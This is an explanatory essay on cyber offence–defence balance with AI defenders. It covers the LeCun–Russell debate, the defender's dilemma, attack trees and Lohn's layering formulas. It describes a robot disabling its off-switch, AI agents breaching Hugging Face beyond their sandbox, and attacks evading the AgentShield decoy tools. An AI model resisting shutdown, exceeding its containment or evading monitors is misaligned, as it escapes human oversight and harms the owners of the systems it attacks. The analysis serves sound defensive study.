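# Many cooperating defensive AI systems against one adaptive adversary: can the defenders keep pace?

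## What is the contest, and who expects the defenders to win?

Cooperative AI defence is the use of several AI systems to protect something, usually a computer network, against an adversary who keeps searching for a way in. The defending systems, together called a defender ensemble, may divide the work or share what they learn. The adversary may be a criminal group, a government, or an AI system that no longer does what its operators want, and it can also use AI. Some researchers expect numerous, specialised defenders to win. Others answer that the defenders must succeed every time and the attacker only once, a claim that security specialists call the defender's dilemma. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, but one much-discussed argument that the defenders will win is about robots.

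### The exchange of 2019

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. The article did not mention defensive machines. They came up in the public Facebook thread that followed, which is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

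Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, objected that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. He described a toy problem in which a robot earns its only reward by fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is ε, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − ε to the robot and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best plan always includes pressing it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

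LeCun gave five answers. The first four were that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, that a sane designer would write safeguards into its objective, that a competent designer would leave a way to add more, and that any machine, however clever, can be physically attacked. The fifth, which started the argument about defenders, was that a second machine built only to neutralise the hostile one would win every time if it had similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones".

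Zador suggested building "protector robots" whose only aim is to stop other robots from killing humans, and arming them at least as well as the coffee robots. These protectors would deter attackers as well as defeat them, whereas LeCun's machine only defeats them. In the toy problem, if a robot that presses the button has a chance c of being destroyed before it delivers the coffee, pressing is worth only 1 − c, and the robot leaves the button alone whenever c is larger than ε. Russell replied that this changed the problem he had set, called the solution "frankly terrifying", and said he supposed the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve.

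He did not spell out the objection. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, said he took the NRA remark to mean that defensive robots could leave people worse off, because they carry weapons and can have the same value misalignment (a gap between what a machine pursues and what people want) as the machines they guard against. LeCun answered that such defenders would be more like police than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI systems, not humans.

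The police comparison defines whom the defenders may act against, but they will respect that limit only if somebody builds it into them correctly, as with any other objective. LeCun separately proposed addressing that difficulty by having equally powerful AI systems set the objectives, much as one neural network judges another's output in a generative adversarial network. Bengio pointed out that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a judge that never changes does not work. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo reproduces a later interview in which he challenged the comparison, telling LeCun that police hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of freely available AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons although the police have the legal monopoly. That is true but not reassuring, and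 when Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said he considered such weapon ownership a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

By March 2024 the argument had shifted from specialisation, on which it rested in 2019, to numbers and the spread of knowledge. Either argument could hold without the other. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said that many groups would build AI systems and that some of these would be safe and controllable, so people could use the good ones against any that went rogue. Bad actors would not have superior technology, he argued, because breakthroughs spread quickly, and he said that others had reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months. He also said that a hostile government's persuasion system would never reach its human target, because it would have to get past the target's own AI assistant, which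 would work like a spam filter. When Fridman raised nuclear weapons as a case where it mattered who got there first, LeCun replied that the parallel fails because AI advances continuously and no single event would put one side far ahead.

### Three premises

The fifth answer of 2019 is a single sentence, but it contains three premises that later evidence can test.

One assumption is that the two sides have equal resources. LeCun referred to "similar amounts" of computing in 2019, an assistant "at least as smart" as the attacker in 2024, and "smarter, good AIs" in the conversation with Perrigo. Each version assumes a stronger defender than the last, which makes victory more plausible, but that strength is harder to guarantee. The relevant evidence is what the two sides spend, and how much more a defender must spend to offset an increase by the attacker. Equal totals may also mislead, because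 a defender has to spread its computing over everything it guards, while an attacker can concentrate its computing on one spot.

LeCun offered no evidence in the thread that specialisation gives defenders an advantage. A chess program does beat a general assistant at chess, but an attacker can choose its method, and a defender specialised in one kind of attack gains little when the attacker picks another. Experiments that set specialised defenders against attackers free to change their methods can test this premise, though the word "always" makes it hard to confirm.

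The last premise is that the defensive systems stay loyal. In 2019 LeCun could call the matter premature because nobody had a design for an autonomous machine of any real intelligence. That argument no longer holds, since in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Speaking to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them. If he is right, the agents had no wish to dominate, but there is little assurance about the next group of agents unless the engineering improves. That includes defensive agents, which also follow human instructions inside human-built limits and need wide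 access to the systems they protect.

### A hospital under attack

A hypothetical hospital can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary. Its network connects patient records, email, scanners, infusion pumps and a gateway that doctors use to log in from home, and several AI systems defend it.

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make a system do what its owner forbids. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability*, covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. A scanner that runs any command a stranger sends it therefore has a vulnerability, and so does a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds like a surgeon. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of such flaws, notes that they can arise at any stage from design to deployment. A hospital can therefore create a vulnerability in a sound scanner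 by connecting it to the wrong part of the network.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. For the scanner, it might be a short program that sends the forbidden command. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describes a patch as an action or tool that "removes or reduces" a vulnerability. Some patches only reduce it, by making the flaw harder to use. Even if the scanner's manufacturer has written a patch, the hospital stays exposed until somebody installs the patch on every scanner.

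The attack surface is everything in the system that an adversary can reach and try to exploit, including the login gateway, each mailbox, the scanners, the help desk's telephone, and the contractor who services the pumps. It grows whenever the hospital connects something new. Each AI defender also adds to it. For example, outsiders can send text to a defender that reads incoming email.

An adaptive adversary observes the defence and changes its next attempt accordingly. If the hospital's mail filter rejects infected attachments, the adversary sends links, and if the filter starts rejecting those, it rewords the message until a version gets through. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that the main weakness of present safeguards against the misuse of AI agents is that adversaries can adapt to them. Most of these safeguards are preset rules and limits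 at particular stages, such as controls on training data, a model's outputs or who may use it. All of them rely on assumptions about what attackers can do and afford, and those assumptions become less reliable as capable agents spread.

A general adversary is not limited to one technique or one kind of target. The persistent emailer in the last paragraph is adaptive but not general. A general adversary might give up on email and telephone the help desk or bribe the contractor. It doesn't have to be a superintelligence or even a machine. In the 2019 thread, Bengio worried about a single person unleashing a dangerous AI system on the world out of stupidity or greed, and he thought this was a serious concern at levels of capability much lower than superintelligence.

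### Four jobs for the defenders

The hospital's AI systems have four jobs. The first is to find and repair vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, by reading code, checking settings and installing patches. The second is to block attacks as they arrive, as the mail filter does and LeCun's AI assistant would do for its owner. The third is for other defenders to detect and evict any intruder that gets through. If a scanner begins copying patient records at night, for example, they detect this, cut the scanner off from the network and cancel the stolen passwords. The fourth is to recover by restoring the hospital's records from clean copies while keeping the wards running.

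An ensemble can be excellent at one job and poor at another. It matters, then, which job an optimist has in mind.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has made one of the strongest recent claims about the first job, concluding that the defects are finite and that defenders can find them all. In April 2026 its *The zero-days are numbered* reported fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to identify. Mozilla argues that attackers have long had the advantage because the attack surface was too large to defend fully and they needed only one way in. Even a browser with several layers of defence was vulnerable, since attackers combined a bug in the code that displays web pages with a second bug in the sandbox around it. An attacker could put months of skilled human work into finding a single flaw that no automatic tool would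 find. If AI makes all such flaws cheap to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla adds that it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found.

This success is in tension with LeCun's premise about specialisation, because more general models did part of the defenders' work better than specialised tools. Mozilla's specialised tools were largely fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input to see what breaks, and they covered the code unevenly. The improvement came from frontier models that can reason through source code as a human expert does. An earlier round with Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, had already led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. This evidence comes from one browser, so it does not refute LeCun's general claim.

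Others are also optimistic, but with conditions. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming that they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Later in the year, Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* credited defenders with "at least a temporary advantage" and said their immediate challenge was to move from finding flaws to fixing them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, went further. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he thinks cybersecurity naturally favours defence once people organise themselves properly, because an AI system that can prove hard mathematical theorems can also prove that a program is secure. He has a financial stake in this,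 with almost 90% of his net worth in cryptocurrency. He also acknowledged that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. For the hospital, a proof about the scanner's software would be valuable, but attackers could still deceive the help desk staff as easily as before.

### Two meanings of keeping pace

Mozilla looks forward to "a future much better than just keeping up". "Keeping up" has two meanings, and an ensemble of defenders can achieve one without achieving the other.

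In the first meaning, the defenders keep pace if they hold the rate of successful attacks steady while the attackers improve. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) makes this precise with a mathematical model in which the number of exploits either stays bounded or grows without limit. Vulnerabilities arrive at a rate γ, attackers attract more attackers, and the defenders divide a fixed budget b between discovering vulnerabilities and patching them. In one simulated setting, with γ = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the expected number of exploits was lowest when one of the two defensive rates was (b + γ)/2 = 0.5 and the other was the remaining 0.2. This split was best however strongly attackers attracted one another, and it also let the defence withstand stronger attraction before exploits grew without limit. A defender with a large enough budget to keep exploits bounded can therefore still fail to do so by dividing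 it badly.

In the model, AI speeds up both the arrival of attackers and the discovery and patching of vulnerabilities. The rate at which new vulnerabilities appear stays fixed to isolate the effect of the other changes. That is a reasonable choice for a model, but Mozilla's own caveat is that this rate could rise. As AI writes more of the world's software, code may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs may multiply as fast as AI can find them, or faster.

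In the second meaning, the defenders keep pace only if they never suffer an irreversible failure, a successful attack after which they cannot recover or try again. Holding the rate of breaches steady is not enough. Suppose the hospital suffers one serious breach a year, and each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, say because it destroys every copy of the records. The chance of getting through fifty years without an irreversible breach is 0.99^50, or about 60%, and it keeps falling towards zero. To survive indefinitely, the hospital must reduce the yearly risk quickly. If the 1% halves every year, the total risk over all future years stays below 2%.

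Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Russell is about which meaning applies. LeCun thinks of AI safety the way engineers think of jet engines, which became reliable over decades of refinement. On the podcast he called it ridiculous to suppose that getting the safeguards slightly wrong would kill everyone. Bengio suspected in 2019 that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9% probability of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Bengio himself worried that there would be little warning and little time to react, because agents' mistakes do more harm as the agents grow more powerful, and may threaten the whole of society.

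## Is one successful exploit enough for the attacker?

Security specialists usually quote the defender's dilemma as a slogan. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The attack surface offers many places to try, and none of them is certain to hold.
2. The attacker goes on trying until one of them fails.
3. A single failure gives the attacker what it wants.

If all three are true, the defenders lose unless they hold every place. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, illustrates this with Alice, who has something to protect, and Mallory, who has a list of attacks. If Mallory will try every attack on the list, Alice has to block them all. Herley doubts that anyone in the field believes this strictly, but he objects that people start from it and then make exceptions without saying where the exceptions begin.

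A defender with many systems is likely to see at least one fail, even if each is very reliable. Suppose a hospital chain runs 1,000 systems, each with a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without failing. If they fail independently, the chance that none of them fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the chain would have to make each system about a hundred times less likely to fail.

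The 37% figure matters to an attacker who will accept any of the 1,000 systems, and to a chain that loses everything when one system falls. It matters much less to anyone else. If each system belonged to a separate hospital, each hospital would still have a 99.9% chance of a year without a successful attack. The figure is therefore alarming only if the other two premises hold, and both are open to challenge.

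### Attackers have budgets

The argument that one successful exploit is enough assumes a persistent attacker, and most people never face one. Herley pointed out that with two billion internet users, even two million attackers, an implausibly large number, would each have 1,000 users to target. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm, which would be very strange if every gap led to a break-in.

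An attacker who wants money must expect to gain more than the attack costs, counting the failures, the search for victims and the work of turning access into cash. A defender has to block everything only if the gain is unlimited or the cost is zero. The search alone can make attacks unprofitable. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find outward signs that are about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Even after decades of work on mammograms, a positive result is only about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it, according to figures Herley cites. Stolen bank passwords are also hard to turn into cash, since banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), an earlier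 Microsoft report, grants that knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor turns this into a rule: defenders are winning as long as finding and using a vulnerability undetected costs more than the assets are worth. By this rule, a hospital can make progress without removing any flaws, for instance by storing passwords in a scrambled form that is worth less to a thief. Gaynor adds that the rule fails badly if the defender misjudges the opponent, such as by planning for bored teenagers when the attacker is Russian military intelligence. A government that wants one particular set of records doesn't need to profit from the attack.

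AI also weakens Herley's cost argument, because much of the cost he counted was human labour spent on each victim. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger Vauda calculates the cost of an attempt from published figures on Claude Mythos Preview. About 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, so each run cost at most about $20. The runs found a way to crash a machine, not a way to break into a hospital. Still, if a failed attempt costs $20, an attacker can afford many of them, and researching a million victims' dogs may no longer be out of the question.

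### One detection can end the attack

The best-known reply, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009), addresses the premise that a single failure is enough. It accepts that an intruder needs only one victim to compromise an organisation, but adds that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response. Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma. The security entrepreneur Dan Guido used the now common name in *C2* (Guido, 2014), a message to a mailing list. He wrote that his company's product was meant to force an "attacker's dilemma", because attackers also have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every method.

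Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies & a Truth*, developed the idea furthest. He argued that the defender's dilemma describes only the moment of entry, and that an exploit gives the intruder just a foothold. The intruder still has to look around, steal passwords, move to other machines, reach the data and get it out, all without being noticed at any stage. Bianco worked for Splunk, which sells monitoring software, and Guido also had a product to sell, but their commercial interests don't affect the arithmetic.

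If an attack takes ten steps after entry and the defenders have a 10% chance of detecting each one, the chance that the attacker completes all ten undetected is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The defenders therefore catch about two intruders in three. With thirty steps, the attacker's chance drops to 4%. The 37% above came from the same kind of multiplication, but here it favors the defenders.

The calculation is just as sensitive to its assumptions. It treats a detection as the end of the attack. If the defenders act on only half of their detections, the chance of stopping the intruder at each step is 5%, and the attacker gets through 60% of the time. If a caught attacker can start again, five separate attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Bejtlich also warned that detection depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which the security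 team often doesn't control because other departments own the computers.

The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026 required many steps after the first exploit. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, it began with a malicious dataset that ran the attacker's code when Hugging Face's systems processed it. The intruder then took over the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that most of its 17,600 actions failed, but together they steadily advanced the attack. If each action had independently carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a response that stopped the attack, the chance of completing them all would have been about one in 44 million.

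The chances weren't independent, and detecting the intruder wasn't enough to stop it. Hugging Face's own AI detected the attack. Vauda recounts that it connected the scattered signals correctly but gave the alert too low a severity to wake the staff on call. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. So the attacker's dilemma did expose the intruder, but too late to keep it out of the data.

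An attacker can also choose steps that are harder to see. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) tests automated defenders against simulated attackers on a map of possible attack steps. The defenders did significantly worse against an attacker trained by trial and error than against attackers that followed fixed search rules, and the trained attacker reached the most goals on average. This may be because it favoured a route through software vulnerabilities, which was quicker and had fewer observable steps. If an attacker found a four-step route with a 2% chance of detection at each step, it would succeed 92% of the time, and the defender's good odds on the ten-step route would not help.

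### Any path, but every step on it

A diagram called an attack tree can show both dilemmas together. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it are below, each divided into smaller tasks. At an OR node, the attacker needs to complete only one of the tasks below, while an AND node requires all of them. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, traces the idea to a "threat tree" by Weiss, but the standard introduction is by Bruce Schneier.

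*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a thief who can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination, or arranging for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening in on the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers aloud, so those two steps form an AND node. The cost of the whole attack is calculated from the bottom of the tree up, by adding the costs at each AND node and taking the cheapest option at each OR node. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are then cheaper than bribery, and raising the bribe from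 $60,000 to $80,000 adds no security.

Probabilities work similarly. Suppose an attacker wants to copy a hospital's patient records and has a 30% chance of getting in by email, 20% through the help desk and 10% through the contractor who services the pumps. Whichever way it gets in, the attacker must then reach the records server unseen (a 50% chance) and copy the records out unseen (a 40% chance). Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the first row of this table.

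| Hospital's defences | By email | By help desk | By contractor | Attacker's best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 6% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Email entrance closed completely | 0% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of copying out unseen cut from 40% to 20% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Halving the attacker's chance at a step that all three paths share helps more than completely closing the likeliest entrance. In the first row, an attacker who can make an independent attempt by each path has about a 12% chance of success, so the number of paths matters as well as how likely the best one is to succeed.

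*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) turns the same idea into a game. In each round the defender inspects one point on the map, chosen at random with set probabilities, and the attacker succeeds if its path avoids that point. If the hospital's three paths never met, the defender could not guarantee more than a one-in-three chance of catching the attacker. But all three cross the records server, so the defender can catch the attacker every time by inspecting there.

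Later researchers have made these trees more exact. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) includes a node for steps that must happen in a fixed order, and *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) adds the defender's countermeasures, so an analyst can also ask how long detection takes. The numbers at the bottom of the tree are still the weak point. In *How hard can it be?* (2024), Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues estimated them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of recorded attack methods, by counting how often attackers had used each technique for each purpose. They acknowledge that the catalogue covers only publicly known attacks and doesn't record how often a technique works. A tree can also miss paths that nobody has thought of, and a general adversary will look for them.

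### Eighteen asymmetries

Whether an attack path exists, who looks for it and what lies along it depend on the wider circumstances of attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It examines how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument, but doesn't weigh them against each other. Arguments in the same row below don't correspond to each other.

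| Said to favour defence | Said to favour offence |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| They can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| They can watch their own networks | Attackers choose when |
| They can install computing power on site | Attackers choose their goal |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
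| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep services running reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk retaliation | Many systems repeat the same weakness |
| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on one shared component |

Each column shows one of the two dilemmas, and Lohn accepts both. The attacker has to get past every defence within a campaign, but needs only one campaign to succeed. In an attack tree, this is an OR across campaigns, each of which is an AND across defences.

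Defenders outnumber attackers, since almost everyone who owns a computer has something to defend and relatively few people attack. This advantage comes mainly from sharing, because once one defender recognises an attack, the others can receive its signature automatically. Attackers who share their tools risk exposing them to defenders. AI could multiply the defenders at each target, but it could also multiply the attackers and the amount of software to defend. Having more defenders does little to protect a hospital if each one guards a different target and they share nothing.

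In a thought experiment by Lohn, a strong defensive AI finds and blocks a million methods of attack, while a weak offensive AI finds only a thousand. If any of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If there are 1,001,000 methods in all and each side finds its share at random, the defender has blocked 99.9% of them. The chance that it has blocked all of the attacker's thousand is about 37%, the same figure as for the hospital chain, so the attacker gets in nearly two times in three. Lohn also gives the opposite case, in which the defender finds everything the attacker finds, and the attacker has no way in. The outcome therefore depends more on whether the two sides find the same methods than on how many each side finds.

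A ransomware gang can choose its target, so it can pick the hospital or school with the worst defences. Someone who needs to unlock the doors of one particular building has to get past that building's defences. This is why an attack on any one of 1,000 systems can be likely to fail, even though at least one of the 1,000 is likely to be breached. If AI gives small organisations the protection that only large companies can afford now, the gang will have fewer easy victims. Lohn thinks small organisations might even become the harder targets, since they have less to attack. AI could also help attackers find victims that are both poorly defended and rich, though simple methods such as mass emailing and scanning the internet already do this well.

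Defenders of a network decide what connects to what, who may open which files, and whether a particular system should exist at all. This gives them more control than defenders on land, who can dig trenches and lay mines, and whom attackers must outnumber three to one by a common rule of thumb. The hospital can force every path through the records server, or make an intruder wait for a person to approve any large transfer. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, concludes that defenders could use such delays to gain more from AI than attackers do, but that this advantage is far from guaranteed. Defenders may also not know their own network best. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and secured it.

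Defenders can also plant decoys. *AgentShield* (2026) gives an AI agent fake tools that it has no legitimate reason to use, so a call to one reveals that someone has hijacked the agent. Its developers ran 48 attacks designed to evade the traps against four models, in three languages, three times each. Of the two commercial models, GPT-5-mini refused every attack, and the traps caught all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. On the open models, 5 of 17 successful attacks escaped detection on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. Some escaped because Llama added spaces to bank account numbers, which broke an exact-match check. These are the developers' own figures for rather old models, and a fixed set of 48 attacks is a milder test than an opponent who keeps revising. Still, they suggest that decoys can raise the chance of detection well above the 10% used earlier, at least until an attacker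 finds a gap in them.

### When one exploit is enough

One successful exploit is enough when the first breach achieves the attacker's goal, the defenders find out too late to prevent or undo the harm, and failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

One exploit can be enough if the system it breaches holds what the attacker wants. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a vulnerability that let outsiders read other people's private information from web servers. Websites let customers fetch their own data from the same machines that hold everyone else's, so there were few further defences to pass. A hospital website where patients look up their test results may have the same layout, in which case defenders would have few chances to catch an intruder. The answer also depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who gets a bank password still has more work to do, but Herley notes that someone who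 only wants to embarrass a celebrity is finished after logging in.

Defenders respond too late if the attacker can get from the breach to the harm before they notice and act. If AI speeds up the attacker more than the defenders, an attack that the defenders used to stop halfway can succeed even though they have become faster. How long they have to respond also depends on the type of harm. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer the next day, but nobody can recall a patient's record once a stranger has copied it, and the defenders as a group cannot recover from some failures.

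Failures usually harm the attacker because they can reveal its methods and the machines it works from. Bianco argues that defenders who respond quickly force the attacker to keep replacing both. But this applies only to failures that the defenders can see. An attacker can use its own computers to search publicly available code for flaws, and can practise on a copy of a defence. Bejtlich warned in *The Problem with Automated Defenses* (2009), a month after describing the intruder's dilemma, that automated defences are the easiest to penetrate because an intruder can try them repeatedly. AI defenders have the same weakness. Lohn observes that an attacker could test a manipulation billions of times on an AI system, or on one like it, before using it on the real target, which is impossible with a human guard. If the hospital buys a widely sold AI mail filter, the attacker can buy one too, test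 its messages there, and send the hospital only one that gets through.

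## How many layers of defence hold off a growing number of attacks?

An attacker usually has to get past several layers of defence to reach a hospital's records, and a mail filter they have learned to beat in private is only one of them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how many layers a defender needs if AI lets attackers make millions of attempts. Worms and botnets already make millions, but each attempt is a copy of the last. A target that stops one copy generally stops them all, so a million copies count as one attempt. AI attackers might instead try something different each time, or learn from each failure. Lohn's results favour the defender when attempts merely vary, but layers help much less against an attacker that learns.

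### Varied attempts

Suppose that an attack must pass n layers, and that each layer has a chance p of failing against any given attempt, independently of the others. An attempt gets through only if every layer fails, which has probability p^n. The chance that all of N attempts fail is (1 − p^n)^N, so the chance L of at least one breach is:

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L, the chance that at least one attack gets through, is small, it is close to N × p^n, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each layer fails, and n is the number of layers. Each extra attempt adds p^n to this product, while each extra layer multiplies the whole product by p. If each layer fails half the time, one extra layer offsets a doubling of the attempts, and ten extra layers offset a thousandfold increase.

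Lohn starts with ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time. Together they keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. The table applies his formula to larger numbers of attempts, keeping the chance of a breach at that level.

| Attempts | Layers needed if each fails 43% of the time | Failure rate allowed per layer if there are only ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 43% |
| 5 million | 27 | 11% |
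| 5 trillion | 43 | 2.7% |

A defender facing a million times as many attempts can therefore add 17 weak layers, or keep ten layers and make each about four times less likely to fail. Lohn gives every layer the same failure probability, p. This is a cautious assumption, because layers with unequal probabilities but the same average would let fewer attempts through. For example, two layers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of all attempts, while one that always fails and one that never fails let through none.

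Whether it is cheaper to add layers or improve them depends on how much good layers cost. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), an earlier version of the theory, assumes that a layer's price rises steeply as its failure rate approaches that of the best product available. If the best product is almost perfect, halving a layer's failure rate roughly doubles its price. The total price of reaching a given level of protection is then proportional to 1/(−p ln p), where p is the failure rate of each layer. This price is lowest when p is 1/e, or about 37%, so many mediocre layers cost less than a few excellent ones that give the same protection. Lohn did not fit the assumed price curve to real products.

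### Layers that buy time

The calculation so far is for the strategy Lohn calls a blockade, in which at least one layer has to hold. In his other strategy, delay, no layer has to hold indefinitely, as long as the defenders catch the intruder before the last one falls.

If an intruder spends time τ on each layer and defenders detect intruders at rate λ, detection takes 1/λ on average. The chance of getting past one layer unseen is e^(−λτ), and the chance of getting past all n is e^(−λτn). The product λτ is the ratio of the time spent on each layer to the average detection time. If each layer takes an hour to break and detection also takes an hour on average, λτ is 1, and the intruder gets past each layer unseen about 37% of the time.

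If AI makes both sides ten times faster, each layer takes six minutes to break and detection takes six minutes on average. The ratio is still 1, so a single attempt is no more likely to succeed, but attackers can make more attempts in a year. An attempt ends when the defenders catch the intruder or the intruder breaks the last layer. With many layers, almost every attempt ends in detection, so it lasts about 1/λ, and an attacker that starts again immediately makes about λT attempts in a period T. Lohn's formula for the number of attempts seems to swap the chance of passing a layer with the chance of detection there, but at a ratio of 1, correcting this adds only one layer to his answer.

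Lohn's example has 1,000 attackers and a period 100,000 times as long as it takes to break one layer. If breaking a layer takes an hour, the period is about eleven years, and the attackers make 100 million attempts in total. At a ratio of 1, the defender needs 26 layers to keep the chance of any breach below 0.1%. If both sides then become a million times faster, the defender needs 40 layers.

Suppose instead that the attackers become twice as fast and the defenders do not. The ratio falls to one half, and the defender needs 51 layers. Doubling the attackers' speed alone is worse for the defender than making both sides a million times faster. A defender that kept its 26 layers would suffer more than 200 breaches over the period.

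It is hard to predict how AI will change the ratio. Lohn points out that many of the attacker's tasks are already fast or depend on something AI cannot speed up. Programs already scan networks automatically, a phishing attack cannot proceed until somebody reads the email, and the connection limits how fast files can be stolen. Defenders can also slow an attacker down, for instance by locking an account after a few wrong passwords.

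Attackers often move slowly because moving fast sets off alarms. The formula doesn't account for this, because it keeps the detection rate λ fixed, so an intruder that takes ten times as long has ten times the λτ. But if slowing down tenfold makes the intruder a hundred times harder to notice in any given hour, λτ falls to a tenth of what it was. A defender therefore can't work out how many layers it needs just from how fast an attacker can move.

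The 2019 paper also covers defenders that repair broken layers one at a time while the attacker keeps breaking others. The number of broken layers rises at first and then levels off, because each broken layer gives the defenders another chance to notice something. If the defenders need ten days to find and repair a broken layer, and the attacker needs one day to find and break the next, about ten layers are broken at any time, so eleven layers are enough on average even though the defenders are ten times slower.

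The number of layers needed grows in direct proportion to the number of attackers, so 1,000 attackers would require more than 10,000 layers. Lohn compares this approach to "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for an organisation with many attackers. In this version, damage from all the attackers accumulates in one set of layers, whereas in the earlier formulas each attempt starts against intact layers, so a few extra layers can offset many extra attempts.

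### An attacker that learns

Once an attacker that learns finds a way past one layer, it keeps that way open and works on the next, so it can defeat the layers one at a time instead of having to get past all of them at once.

If 15 layers each fail one time in 20, an attacker that must beat them all in the same attempt needs about 20^15 attempts, or 33 billion billion, which would take about a trillion years at one attempt per second. An attacker that learns from its failures can beat the layers one at a time. It fails 19 times on average before it beats each layer, so it needs about 15 × 19 = 285 attempts, which take less than five minutes at the same rate. A sixteenth layer makes the first attacker's task 20 times longer but adds only about 19 attempts for the learning attacker.

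This contrast may explain why Lohn sounds both hopeful and alarmed in his published work. According to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of an article he wrote that December, AI-assisted hacking is a sign that defence in depth, the practice of layering defences, is breaking down against adaptive attackers at large scale. His formulas support that warning when the attacker learns and goes unnoticed.

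Only detection restores the defenders' advantage. Lohn supposes that the defenders detect each attempt with probability d, then evict the attacker and repair everything it broke. The attacker must then start again from the first layer, so to succeed it has to make all 285 attempts undetected. If d is 5%, the chance of that is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. An alert doesn't have this effect if it fails to wake anyone, as happened at Hugging Face.

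Lohn reduces the calculation to a condition that a viable defence must meet:

nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

N_A is the number of separate attackers, counting one that returns after detection as new. A complete campaign takes roughly n/p attempts, so the defenders would expect to detect it roughly nd/p times. The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly, so the defenders need only a few more expected detections to offset many more attackers.

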